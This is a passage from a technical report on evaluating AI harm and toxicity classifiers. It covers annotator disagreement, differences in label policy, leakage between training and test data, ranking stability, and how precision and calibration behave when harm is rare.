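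Suppose that six of ten annotators call a comment toxic. For comments with about this split, r was 0.291, so p is 0.176. The corrected shares are 65% toxic and 35% harmless (own calculation from the formula). Gordon and colleagues report 54% and 28%, which are in the same proportion, because they count the other 18% as slips and discard them when drawing labels. A classifier that flags the comment agrees with 65% of the corrected labels, but would get full credit under majority voting.

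They report the result as ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. They say in their abstract that the correction reduces performance from 0.95 to 0.73, but those figures describe different classifiers. The 0.95 is the best published model's score on majority labels. The 0.73 is the score of a hypothetical "oracle" that always gives the majority's answer, measured against individual opinions. They also tested one real model against both majority labels and individual opinions.

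| Classifier and measure | Majority labels | Individual primary labels |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle, ROC AUC | 1.000 | 0.734 |
| Real model, ROC AUC | 0.973 | 0.726 |
| Oracle, recall | 1.000 | 0.494 |
| Real model, recall | 0.827 | 0.499 |

The model's answers are the same in both columns. Its recall falls because many individual "toxic" ratings are for comments that most annotators considered harmless, and no single verdict can match both groups. The lower number does not mean that the model is wrong about 27% of comments, or that 73% of people agree with it.

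The oracle's lead over the real model also shrinks, from 2.7 points of AUC to 0.8, so getting better at predicting the majority's answer would hardly help. A classifier could still have an AUC above 0.734 if it ranked comments by the share of people who find them toxic, because the oracle outputs only yes or no (own inference).

The size of the correction is uncertain. The oracle's AUC is 0.697 if no slips are removed and 0.806 if slips are estimated another way. Gordon and colleagues checked the method on 577 comments that at least one annotator had labelled three or more times. The correction closed about a third of the gap between the original AUC and the value calculated from those annotators' usual answers. Repeat labels also can't reveal a lasting misunderstanding. The DICES raters who judged the user instead of the chatbot would probably do so again, and the method would count their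 mistake as a settled opinion.

The toxicity result predates today's guard models, and nobody seems to have repeated the full procedure on them. In the closest test, *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) ran five guard models on Civil Comments but scored them against majority labels. Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian and WildGuard had AUCs between 0.57 and 0.72, while a small classifier trained on the same collection reached 0.97. Yadav's sample over-represents disputed comments, which makes the task harder. Yadav also notes that developers tune guard models to catch clear policy violations, not to rank borderline comments by how many people find them toxic. Much of the gap may therefore come from the models' different purposes.

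### Test sets with different policies

The common test sets also differ in how strict their labels are. Flagging borderline prompts raises a classifier's score on AegisSafetyTest but lowers it on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, so Qwen3Guard does better on the first in strict mode and on the other two in loose mode. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes the same pattern in WildGuard, which fits the AegisSafetyTest labels well but flags too many prompts on OpenAI Moderation.

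The Qwen Team found the policies less consistent for prompts than for responses. It suggests that this is because some test-set makers accept a borderline prompt, since the chatbot may still answer it safely, while others want to stop it before it reaches the chatbot. Either approach can make sense, depending on how much an operator trusts the chatbot.

If a new classifier gains two points on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation but loses two on AegisSafetyTest, it may simply flag less than its predecessor. Gains on both strict and permissive sets are better evidence of an improvement.

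Ding and colleagues tested the effect of strictness by scoring classifiers on the same 2,000 prompts under three policies. Annotators sorted the prompts into five severity levels, from benign to extreme. The strict policy allows only benign prompts, the moderate one also allows low-severity prompts, and the loose one allows everything up to moderate severity. For classifiers that output a probability or a severity level, the researchers used validation data to choose a separate threshold for each policy. They gave general models such as GPT-5 a written description of the policy.

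| F1 on the same prompts | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| BingoGuard-8B | 81.8 | 72.5 | 68.3 |
| WildGuard | 78.8 | 74.4 | 59.2 |
| Doubao-1.8 | 78.1 | 79.9 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5 | 71.0 | 77.6 | 71.3 |
| FlexGuard, tuned thresholds | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |

Qwen3Guard beats GPT-5 by 12 points under the strict policy and trails it by 4 under the loose one. Prevalence explains part of Qwen3Guard's drop, because half the prompts are harmful under the strict policy but only a quarter are under the loose one. If its recall and false-alarm rate stayed constant, that change alone would reduce its F1 from 83 to about 71 (own calculation, assuming equal numbers of false alarms and misses under the strict policy). But GPT-5's score barely changed despite the same shift in prevalence.

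FlexGuard, Ding and colleagues' own classifier, averages 81.8 over the three policies, 4.5 points more than its closest rival, Doubao. But on five public prompt sets with their original labels, it averages 84.0, level with Qwen3Guard in loose mode and slightly behind BingoGuard's 84.4. Ding and colleagues trained FlexGuard on severity scores that follow the same five levels as their test labels, which may explain much of its lead on their test.

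### The case for a single label

Many products still need one verdict per item, because an operator either blocks a message or delivers it. A company with a fixed policy wants to know how well a classifier applies that policy, not how many people disagree with it.

Annotators can apply a policy consistently if it is detailed enough. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts.

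| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally find the post hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition didn't help, and annotators who received it seem to have fallen back on their own views. Röttger and colleagues therefore advise dataset makers to decide in advance whether to record annotators' opinions or have everyone apply one written policy. Vague instructions followed by a majority vote achieve neither. Oesterling and colleagues note that BeaverTails and WildGuard's data come with yes-or-no labels but no detailed guidelines, which makes it hard to tell whose judgement a higher score reflects.

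Recent safety studies also show high agreement when annotators have a written policy, with some exceptions. Suleymanov and colleagues had three annotators apply the MLCommons policy to responses from nine sets of mostly adversarial prompts. Kappa averaged 0.79 but was only 0.48 on one set of disguised requests. In *BabelSafe* (2026), ten people judged each sampled response against a stated rule, and the majority agreed with the dataset's model-written label for 82.7% of responses. Annotators with a written policy can still disagree when it doesn't cover a case or when a clear rule is hard to apply.

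High agreement shows that annotators interpret the policy the same way, but the policy may still be wrong for another product. A majority label is therefore most useful when the test set's policy closely matches the operator's.

### Ways to score disputed items

Per-annotator scores show how much of a gain comes from items on which annotators disagree. When the two classifiers disagree on an item and a share s of annotators sides with the new one, the new classifier earns s and the older one 1 − s, a difference of 2s − 1 instead of a whole item. In the invented comparison on 1,725 items, the new classifier led by 18 items, or 1.04 accuracy points. If annotators had split two to one on every item where the classifiers disagreed, the lead would shrink to six items, or 0.35 points (own calculation).

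This kind of scoring requires the individual labels, which many test-set makers don't publish. It also gives every annotator equal weight, so the views of small groups still count for little. Developers may still return to yes-or-no labels. *Bielik Guard* (2026) describes a Polish classifier trained on the share of annotators who chose each harm category, but its developers convert that share to yes or no using a 60% threshold before calculating F1.

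Operators can use a third class, such as "controversial", to see which verdicts may depend on their policy. But it may not identify the items people disagree about. The Qwen Team created its "controversial" training labels by finding items on which a stricter and a more permissive version of its own model disagreed. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) likewise derives three intermediate levels from disagreements between three guard models. Yadav found that one commercial classifier's confidence was no better than chance at identifying the comments that divided people most.

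Human annotators can use intermediate categories consistently. In a study by He and colleagues, two annotators chose between four labels (allow, warn, review and refuse) and agreed on 85.5% of their initial labels. When both chose either warn or review, they picked the same one 91% of the time. But most public test sets have only yes-or-no labels, so testers again have to choose a mode, counting "controversial" as either harmful or not.

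Leaving out disputed items avoids that choice and makes the labels look more reliable. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, keeping only high-confidence items raises the judges' kappa from 0.23 to 0.81. Gordon and colleagues object that operators will still encounter the difficult items.

Policies supplied at run time let an operator set the rules instead of accepting those a classifier learned in training. OpenAI's 2025 report on its two gpt-oss-safeguard models, *Performance and baseline evaluations*, gives an F1 of 82.9 for both on OpenAI Moderation, compared with 80.4 and 78.7 for the general models they came from. OpenAI made that test set and ran it with its own internal policies, so it was well placed to supply rules that matched the labels. On ToxicChat, OpenAI used a short hand-written prompt, and the two models scored 79.3 and 79.9, slightly below GPT-5's 81.0.

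OpenAI also ran a harder internal test in which a model receives several policies at once and must classify each text correctly under all of them. The larger safeguard model did so for only 46.3% of texts. OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than one that reasons from the policy.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests whether a classifier follows the supplied policy by pairing the same image with two policies that require opposite verdicts and giving credit only if both answers are right. A classifier can't do well by being generally strict or permissive. *SafePyramid* (2026) tests text classifiers in more detail by requiring them to identify which of the supplied rules a conversation violates.

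Run-time policies also make results sensitive to wording. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tests four language models with reworded policies that keep the same meaning. Even on unambiguous items, the measured effect of rewording on verdicts ranged from 2.7% for GPT-5.4-mini to 21.5% for Gemini. A tester comparing two such classifiers should therefore try several equivalent wordings before treating a one-point lead as real.

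## Overlap between training data and test data

A classifier can also match a test set's labels because its developers trained it on data from the same source. If the training data include the test items, the score partly measures memory. If the training data include only similar items, the classifier may really be better at that kind of text, but its lead may disappear on other kinds.

### From copied items to shared annotators

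Overlap counts as leakage when training gives the classifier the verdict on a particular test item. In the plainest case, a test prompt appears word for word in the training data along with its label. This can happen by accident because developers merge many public datasets that borrow from one another. For example, BeaverTails takes its prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, as Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) note in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*. AegisSafetyTest also draws on Anthropic's data, so a developer who trains on BeaverTails and avoids everything named Aegis could still train on some AegisSafetyTest prompts.

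Test items that nearly copy training items are also leakage. Even if the request has been translated, reworded slightly or put inside a well-known jailbreak template, the classifier was still trained on the underlying request and its label.

Two datasets can also share prompts but pair them with different responses, as SafeRLHF and BeaverTails do. This overlap is leakage if the task is to label prompts, but only partial leakage if the task is to label responses, because a new answer to an old prompt may deserve a different label. A classifier trained on BeaverTails can still learn which prompts tend to get harmful answers, so its SafeRLHF score is not fully independent of its training data.

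Training on a dataset's official training split and testing on its test split is not leakage. The makers divided the data for that purpose, and the score measures how well the classifier handles new items from the same source. But a classifier that wasn't trained on that split has had less exposure to the source's style, policy and labelling habits.

Overlap is hardest to see when the training and test texts differ but the same people or models labelled both. Choi and colleagues used the same pipeline to build the training and test data for ExpGuard, a classifier for finance, medicine and law. GPT-4o wrote prompts around technical terms, and three other language models voted on the labels. Experts then rechecked only the financial test items. Training on the target distribution is ordinary practice, and it is useful to an operator who would label items the way those three models did. For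 other operators, part of ExpGuard's lead may come from labelling patterns that the training and test data share.

### Searching training data for test items

The usual search compares short sequences of words, called n-grams:

1. Convert all texts to the same format, for example by removing capitals and extra spaces.
2. Split each test item into overlapping sequences of n words, often three.
3. Compute the item's containment in each training text, which is the share of its sequences that also occur there.
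4. Flag the item if its highest containment exceeds a threshold such as 0.7. Very short items need an exact match, because a greeting can match by coincidence.
5. Run positive controls by planting known copies in the training data and checking that the search finds them.
6. Read the flagged items, then rescore the classifier without them.

In an example made up for this report, the test prompt "how do I remove a coffee stain from a carpet" has eight three-word sequences. A training prompt that differs only in saying "a wool carpet" contains seven of them, so containment is 0.88 and the search flags the item. The training prompt "what takes a coffee stain out of a carpet" contains only one, "a coffee stain", so containment is 0.13 and the search misses the overlap, even though the two prompts have the same meaning.

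Embedding search can find such paraphrases by representing texts as vectors and flagging pairs whose vectors point in nearly the same direction. Zhu and colleagues compared text vectors to find label errors, and Choi and colleagues used embedding search to remove near-duplicates from their data, with a cosine similarity cut-off of 0.9. A multilingual embedding model can also match translations. But a harmful request and a harmless question about the same topic may have similar vectors, so a person has to check the matches. The positive controls should include paraphrases and translations as well as exact copies.

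Outsiders can run these searches only if developers publish their training data. GuardReasoner's training data is public, for example, but the original Llama Guard's is not.

### The HiveTraceGuard-Pro audit

In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) audited their own classifier, a small model for Russian and English, in unusual detail. They searched for three-word sequences shared between 736,803 texts from the training corpus and nearly every test set they used. When they planted exact copies of test items, containment, the measure of overlap, was 1.0, and for copies shortened by a fifth it was at least 0.7.

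| Test set | Share of items with overlap | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, Russian | 27.1% | 200 verbatim copies with real content |
| Aegis 2.0 prompts | 21.3% | 176 verbatim copies with real content |
| S-Eval attacks | 10.0% | All in one category, built from public jailbreak templates |
| ToxicChat | 3.2% | Measured on all 10,166 prompts, not only the test half |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.4% | |
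| Prompt injection, English | 0.07% | Translations of the items in the Russian set |

The first and last rows show the method's main weakness, which is that it misses copies in another language. Both sets contain the same 4,417 attacks, but the search found overlap only in the set whose language matches the training copies. It also can't detect items disguised by swapped letters or inserted symbols. All the rates are therefore minimums.

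Oblakov and colleagues had screened their data against Aegis 2.0 before training, but this did not prevent the overlap. The stage that supplied most of the corpus removed only exact matches of at least 40 characters. Stricter rules removed too much, and one that compared four-character sequences would have discarded 92% to 96% of the candidate data.

An overlap rate of 21.3% inflates the score by much less than 21.3%, because the classifier would have answered most of the leaked items correctly anyway. If a share o of the items leaked and the classifier errs on a share e of new items, memorizing all the leaked items would raise its accuracy by o × e. With 21.3% overlap and an error rate of 18%, about what HiveTraceGuard-Pro has on the Aegis 2.0 prompts, memorization could add at most 3.8 accuracy points, or about 3.6 F1 points. On ToxicChat, with 3.2% overlap and an error rate of 5%, it could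 add at most 0.16 accuracy points, but about 1.1 F1 points because only about 7% of the prompts are toxic (own calculations; the F1 figures assume equal numbers of false alarms and misses).

On the Aegis 2.0 prompts, the measured effect was smaller. When Oblakov and colleagues removed the 199 exact matches, F1 went from 82.29 to 82.30. Removing every prompt with at least 50% containment lowered it by 1.4 points, to 80.9, but this also removed a fifth of the set and may have changed its difficulty. On ToxicChat, removing overlapping prompts changed F1 by up to 1.7 points, more than the estimated 1.1, possibly because it also changed the mix of prompts. Most of the 14 rivals in their main comparison still scored higher than HiveTraceGuard-Pro on both sets.

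Rescoring without the leaked items is uninformative when a classifier makes almost no mistakes. HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed four of the 4,417 Russian attacks, so its recall stays at 99.9% whichever items are removed. Oblakov and colleagues therefore do not treat that figure as a measure of performance on new attacks. They also could not exclude leaked items from the scores of competing classifiers, because each has its own training data and so its own overlap with the test data.

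### Splitting a gain by training source

A reader can check for overlap in distribution without seeing the training text, as long as the developers name their sources. In *GuardReasoner*, for example, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) combined the training splits of four datasets and had GPT-4o write a rationale for each label. The resulting training set, GuardReasonerTrain, has 127,544 examples: 86,759 from WildGuard, 27,186 from BeaverTails, 10,798 from Aegis and 2,801 from ToxicChat. They then tested GuardReasoner on 13 benchmarks, including test splits from all four sources.

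On prompts, the 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner averages 81.1, compared with 78.0 for WildGuard. One can split this lead by grouping the test sets according to whether their source is in the training data, then averaging the differences within each group using the published weights.

| Test set | Items | Source in GuardReasonerTrain | WildGuard | GuardReasoner | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
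| ToxicChat | 2,853 | Yes | 70.8 | 78.8 | +8.0 |
| WildGuardTest | 1,756 | Yes | 88.9 | 89.2 | +0.3 |
| AegisSafetyTest | 359 | Yes | 89.4 | 90.2 | +0.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,680 | No | 72.1 | 72.0 | −0.1 |
| HarmBench prompts | 239 | No | 98.9 | 91.9 | −7.0 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | No | 99.5 | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| **With a matching source** | 4,968 | | | | **+4.7** |
| **Without one** | 2,019 | | | | **−0.9** |
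| **All** | 6,987 | | | | **+3.1** |

GuardReasoner's whole lead over WildGuard comes from ToxicChat, one of the test sets with a matching training source (own calculations). Without that set, GuardReasoner would trail by 0.3 points. Both classifiers' training data include WildGuard's training split, so neither has a special advantage on WildGuardTest, and they are almost level there.

On responses, whether GuardReasoner leads WildGuard on unfamiliar sources depends on how the reader classifies SafeRLHF. GuardReasoner leads by 3.1 points on BeaverTails and WildGuardTest together and by 5.8 on SafeRLHF, but trails by 0.6 on HarmBench and XSTest together. If SafeRLHF counts as unfamiliar, GuardReasoner leads by 3.6 points on unfamiliar sources. If it counts as matched because it shares prompts with BeaverTails, GuardReasoner has no lead on unfamiliar sources (own calculations).

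A split like this can show where a lead is concentrated, but not that the matching data caused it. Testing that requires retraining the classifier without the matching source. Liu, Gao and colleagues did this in an experiment they present as a study of training-set size. Each size they list is exactly that of GuardReasonerTrain with one source removed, so readers can work out which source is missing. The scores are average F1 on the six prompt sets after the first stage of training.

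| Training data | Examples | 1B model | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four sources | 127,544 | 78.6 | 80.0 | 80.4 |
| Without ToxicChat | 124,743 | 78.2 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| Without Aegis | 116,746 | 78.5 | 79.2 | 80.2 |
| Without BeaverTails | 100,358 | 76.1 | 77.7 | 77.8 |

Leaving ToxicChat out of the training data lowers the 8-billion-parameter model's average by only 0.2 points. ToxicChat makes up 41% of that average, so even if the whole loss occurred there, the model's ToxicChat score would fall by only about half a point (own calculation), far too little to explain an eight-point lead over WildGuard. Leaving out BeaverTails lowers the average by 2.5 points, although none of the six prompt sets comes from it. These results suggest that GuardReasoner's lead on ToxicChat is mostly due to something other than training on ToxicChat, but they come from single training runs,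 and gains on other prompt sets could hide a larger loss on ToxicChat.

Results for Roblox Guard 1.0, Nandwana and colleagues' classifier, support this. Its developers do not list ToxicChat among its training sources, but it scores 79.1 on that benchmark, about the same as GuardReasoner. Liu and colleagues reran both models in the RealGuard paper and got 79.9 for Roblox Guard and 78.6 for GuardReasoner. RealGuard, which was trained on GuardReasonerTrain, improves on GuardReasoner more on prompt sets with no matching source in that training data than on those with one.

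### Scores on unfamiliar sources

Roblox Guard's own results look less favourable when split by whether the test set shares a source with its training data. Nandwana and colleagues trained it on Aegis, WildGuard and BeaverTails, plus synthetic data. It beats BingoGuard, an earlier classifier of the same size, on all six test sets from those three sources, by 2.7 points on average. On the six other public sets, it trails BingoGuard by 1.6 points on average. Among those six, it leads by 3.4 points on ToxicChat, 2.6 on SimpleSafetyTests and 1.2 on SafeRLHF, but trails by 0.7 on HarmBench, 7.6 on OpenAI Moderation and 8.5 on XSTest (own calculations, with test sets weighted equally).

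Roblox Guard's largest lead is on RobloxGuard-Eval, a test set that Nandwana and colleagues built from Roblox's own safety policy. Roblox Guard scores 79.6, GPT-4o 66.3 and the other guard models between 3.5 and 55.5. But they had given the same policy to the language model that wrote the synthetic training prompts. When they trained on the public data alone, the score fell to 20.3, well within the range of the other guard models. The lead therefore shows the value of training on the policy an operator will enforce. It is weak evidence that the model adapts to policies it has never seen, although Nandwana and colleagues present it as evidence of that.

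ExpGuard has a similar gap between its own test and public ones. It beats WildGuard by 8.9 points on prompts and 15.3 on responses in Choi and colleagues' test, but on public sets it leads by 1.5 points on prompts and trails by 0.3 on responses. They also retrained it without the finance, medical and legal data:

| ExpGuard's lead over WildGuard on ExpGuard's own test | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
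| All training data | 8.9 | 15.3 |
| Without the specialised data | 0.9 | 14.6 |

The classifier's lead on prompts depends almost entirely on the specialised data, from which it could have learned either the subject matter or patterns in how the labelling models labelled examples. Its lead on responses remains without those data, so specialist knowledge can't be the main reason for it. The same three models probably also labelled the remaining training data, so shared labelling patterns are one possible explanation for the lead on responses.

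Young found a larger drop in accuracy between public prompts and 145 newly written ones. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard falls from 91.0% to 33.8%, and WildGuard from 87.1% to 41.5%. Young suggests that the models may have trained on the public prompts but acknowledges that the data can't prove it. The new prompts were also designed to be harder to recognise as harmful. Because 135 of the 145 are harmful, a classifier that flags everything would score 93% on them. Two of the models that do best on the new prompts, Llama Guard 3 1B and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, wrongly flag about a third of the harmless prompts in the full test.

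### When the second test measures a different task

In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) report an even larger drop. Protectai-v2, a detector with 184 million parameters, had a perfect F1 of 1.000 on 50 items written by a language model, but an F1 of 0.000 on 200 requests from JailbreakBench. They interpret this as evidence that the detector had memorised public data.

The two sets test different tasks, though. The first contains prompt injections and jailbreaks, which try to override a chatbot's instructions or safety training. The JailbreakBench set contains direct requests, half of them harmful, and Young describes the harmful ones as explicit and undisguised. An attacker might use a jailbreak to get a chatbot to fulfil such a request, but the set includes only the requests themselves. A detector designed to find manipulation wouldn't be expected to flag them, and protectai-v2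 flagged almost nothing, harmful or harmless. It may have missed the harmful requests because they contain no attack, whether or not it had memorised anything.

The zero is also inconsistent with how Neves and colleagues describe their scores. They say they tried different thresholds and reported the highest F1. But on a set that is half harmful, a threshold low enough to flag everything would give an F1 of 0.667 (own calculation), so zero can't be the highest. Their own classifier scores 0.714 on this set, only slightly above that baseline, and wrongly flags 53% of the harmless requests.

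A better way to measure performance on new sources is to train on all datasets except one, test on the one left out, and repeat for each dataset. Neves and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by M. Fomin that ordinary splits overstate the AUC of malicious-prompt classifiers by up to 8.4 points compared with this method. The omitted dataset must involve the same task as the others, or the change of task will contribute to any drop in performance.

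### Whether rankings survive new items

A comparison between models can hold even when their scores fall on new data. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Scores fell, but the ranking of the models barely changed. If the better models had led because they were fitted to the old test images, they should have lost their lead on the new ones.

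No one seems to have rebuilt a harm-classification test set in this way and rescored the classifiers. The closest substitutes are new test sets that the older classifiers' developers could not have used. The table compares the classifiers' ranking on public test sets with their ranking on new ones. A rank correlation of 1 means the order is the same, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated (own calculations from the published scores, excluding ExpGuard).

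| New test set | Classifiers compared | Rank correlation with public scores |
|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard's test, prompts | 7 | 0.88 |
| ExpGuard's test, responses | 11 | 0.58 |
| Young's new prompts | 9 | 0.10 |

On ExpGuard's prompts, WildGuard stays first and the three lowest-ranked classifiers keep their places. On ExpGuard's responses, a version of NVIDIA's Aegis classifier rises from eighth to first, and WildGuard drops from first to fourth. The correlation in Young's data is low partly because there are few harmless prompts, which favors classifiers that flag more. But Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and the larger Granite Guardian have similar false-alarm rates, between 8% and 12%, and their order still reverses. Granite Guardian is right on 68 of the new prompts and Qwen3Guard on 49, a larger gap than sampling chance would readily explain (own calculation, z = 2.3 without pairing). All three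 new sets differ from the public ones in subject or difficulty, so none is a rebuild like the one done for ImageNet.

Rankings of harm classifiers may also be less stable than rankings of ImageNet models. ImageNet models usually learn from the same official training set, so their training data resembles the test images to about the same degree. Harm classifiers learn from different mixtures of sources, so changing the test set can remove one classifier's advantage but not another's. Even if the overall order holds, two classifiers a point apart can easily swap places.

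## What a real gain is worth in use

Even if a new classifier's lead is real, an operator needs to know how many more harmful messages it will catch and how many fewer harmless ones it will block. An operator can't get either number from F1, because F1 combines the two kinds of error and depends on the test set's mix of harmful and harmless items, which rarely matches that of real traffic.

### Precision when harm is rare

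Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The table shows how it would classify 10,000 messages, depending on the share that is harmful (own calculations, with both rates held constant).

| Share of messages that are harmful | Harmful messages caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44%, as in the WildGuardTest prompts | 3,960 | 280 | 93.4% | 91.7 |
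| 13%, as in ToxicChat | 1,170 | 435 | 72.9% | 80.6 |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 48.6% | 63.2 |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15.4% | 26.3 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 1.8% | 3.5 |

At 44%, nearly every flag is right. At 1%, more than five flags in six are wrong, although the classifier is the same.

The effect is easiest to follow in odds. With recall r, false-alarm rate f and prevalence p, the odds that a flagged message is harmful are

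(r / f) × p / (1 − p).

With 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, r / f is 18, so at 1% prevalence the odds that a flagged item is harmful are 18 to 99. Raising recall to 95% would lift precision only from 15.4% to 16.1%, while halving the false-alarm rate would lift it to 26.7%. When harm is rare, precision therefore depends mainly on false alarms, and a gain in recall alone barely changes how far an operator can trust a flag.

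### Equal F1, opposite errors

Two classifiers with the same F1 can behave very differently. The two below are invented, and each has an F1 of 90.0 on the labelled WildGuardTest prompts. The last three rows apply their error rates to a million messages, 1% of them harmful (own calculations).

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Misses among 754 harmful prompts | 38 (5.0%) | 113 (15.0%) |
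| False alarms among 945 harmless prompts | 121 (12.8%) | 29 (3.1%) |
| F1 on the test set | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Misses per million messages | 504 | 1,499 |
| False alarms per million messages | 126,800 | 30,400 |
| F1 at 1% prevalence | 13.0 | 34.8 |

On the test set, A is the better choice if a miss is more than about 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm. In the traffic, a miss would have to be about 97 times as bad. That ratio might be reasonable for instructions to build a weapon and absurd for mild insults, so the operator has to decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

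### Error direction in Safety-Flag

Hu designed Safety-Flag to measure error direction (whether a model mostly flags harmless content or misses harmful content) separately from overall accuracy. It contains 198 to 200 items from each of seven test sets. About half of the items are harmful, and Hu converted every label to "flag" or "do not flag". The test sets are BeaverTails, XSTest, WildGuard, Aegis, Ethics (descriptions of moral and immoral acts), ToxiGen (statements about social groups) and ToxiChat (offensive dialogues, unrelated to ToxicChat).

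Hu ran six general-purpose language models, four guard models and three reference models on these items. Two of the most accurate, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-5.4-mini, are less than a point apart, at 86.4% and 85.6%. But Qwen wrongly flags 18.6% of harmless items and misses 8.7% of harmful ones, whereas GPT-5.4-mini wrongly flags 9.7% and misses 19.4%.

The extreme cases are Llama-3.1-8B, which flags 85% of harmless items, and OLMo-2-7B, which misses 54% of harmful ones. Both are general chat models, not guard models. The question format also accounts for much of Llama's 85%. Models chose between option A, "flag", and option B, "do not flag". When Hu swapped the letters on three of the test sets, Llama's average false-alarm rate there fell from 88% to 37% (own average of the published rates), which is still too high.

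The guard models answered in their own formats, so the letters didn't affect them. Hu scored them on six sets, leaving out Ethics because moral judgement isn't their task. The two F1 columns were calculated for this report from the published error rates.

| Guard model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | F1, half harmful | F1, 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% | 88.1 | 12.0 |
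| Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% | 82.5 | 8.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% | 76.9 | 20.4 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 64.8 | 18.9 |

At 1% prevalence, the two guards that came last on balanced data move to the top. This doesn't show that Llama Guard 3 is the best of the four, since it misses a third of the harmful items. The training data for WildGuard and Aegis also overlap with two of the sets, and XSTest's makers wrote many of the harmless items to sound dangerous. Ordinary traffic is mostly easier, so all four false-alarm rates would probably be lower in use, though not necessarily by the same factor.

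Hu combines the two errors into one expected cost per item:

R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss,

where π is the prevalence, FA and Miss are the two error rates, and λ is the cost of a miss in false alarms. Hu's map of the cheapest model covers values of λ from 1 to 10 and favours OLMo at 1% prevalence throughout. The map leaves out the option of flagging nothing, which costs π × λ. At 1% prevalence, that is cheaper than all six general-purpose models until a miss costs about 20 false alarms (own calculation). For traffic like that, the map picks the least bad of several moderators that would do more harm than good.

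### Calibration and human review

Many operators use a classifier's confidence as well as its verdict, for example to block confident cases automatically and send doubtful ones to a person. This depends on calibration. A calibrated classifier is right on 90% of the items to which it assigns 90% confidence. The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error, groups items by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

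In 2024, Liu, Huang and colleagues measured calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, for nine guard models on 12 test sets. WildGuard had the lowest average calibration error on prompts, 14.4%, but its results ranged from 4.4% on SimpleSafetyTests to 33.8% on OpenAI Moderation. On a set of jailbreak prompts, it had an F1 of 92.8 and a calibration error of 34.9%. A high F1 is therefore weak evidence that an operator can rely on the confidence scores. Most models gave the majority of their answers with more than 90% confidence.

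Hu's results from July 2026 are somewhat better for guards, with errors of 7.6% for Aegis, 9.2% for WildGuard, 15.5% for Llama Guard 3 and 17.8% for ShieldGemma. The six general-purpose models averaged 20.5% on the same items. Hu used different test items from the earlier results, and all four guards date from 2024, so the guards' lower errors are not evidence that newer classifiers are better calibrated.

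Overconfidence is fairly easy to reduce. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of a model's answer by a constant fitted on separate labelled data. For Qwen2.5-32B, Hu's fitted constant was 5.9, which turns a confidence of 99% into 69% (own calculation). Across the six general-purpose models, temperature scaling cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any verdicts. Liu, Huang and colleagues found it more useful for responses. For prompts, they had good results with contextual calibration, which corrects a model's bias towards one answer and needs no labelled data.

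A classifier calibrated on balanced data overestimates the probability of harm when harm is rare. On a set that is half harmful, a score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that an item is harmful. At 1% prevalence, the same score means odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8% (own calculation, assuming each class contains the same kinds of items as before). Operators therefore have to calibrate on data with the same prevalence of harm as their own traffic, or correct for the difference.

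Whether human review helps depends on whether the model is less confident on the items it gets wrong. Hu tested this by removing the half of the items each model was least confident about, as if reviewers had taken them over. The error rate on the rest fell from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B, but only from 32.2% to 24.7% for OLMo, which had the lowest calibration error of the five models in Hu's main ranking. Temperature scaling can't fix this because it doesn't change how the items rank by confidence.

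### Measuring precision in live traffic

Live traffic has no labels, but an operator can estimate precision by having reviewers check a random sample of flagged items. If the true precision is 15%, checking 400 flags gives an estimate within about 3.5 points.

Recall is much harder to estimate because the misses are among the messages the classifier passed. With 90% recall, 5% false alarms and 1% prevalence, only about one passed message in 940 is harmful, so reviewers who checked 10,000 of them would find about 11 misses (own calculations).

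A model card describes a model's design, tests and limits. OpenAI's (2026) card for an image classifier that detects child sexual abuse material (CSAM) has separate sections on offline evaluation, which uses a fixed labelled set, and online evaluation. It also has a section on how to understand precision online.

The main online result compares the new classifier with OpenAI's existing tool on images that users had uploaded. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would catch about as much abuse as the old one with 48% fewer flags, and that each flag was about twice as likely to be right. The two estimates are consistent, because finding the same amount of abuse with 52% as many flags raises precision by a factor of 1 / 0.52, or about 1.9 (own calculation).

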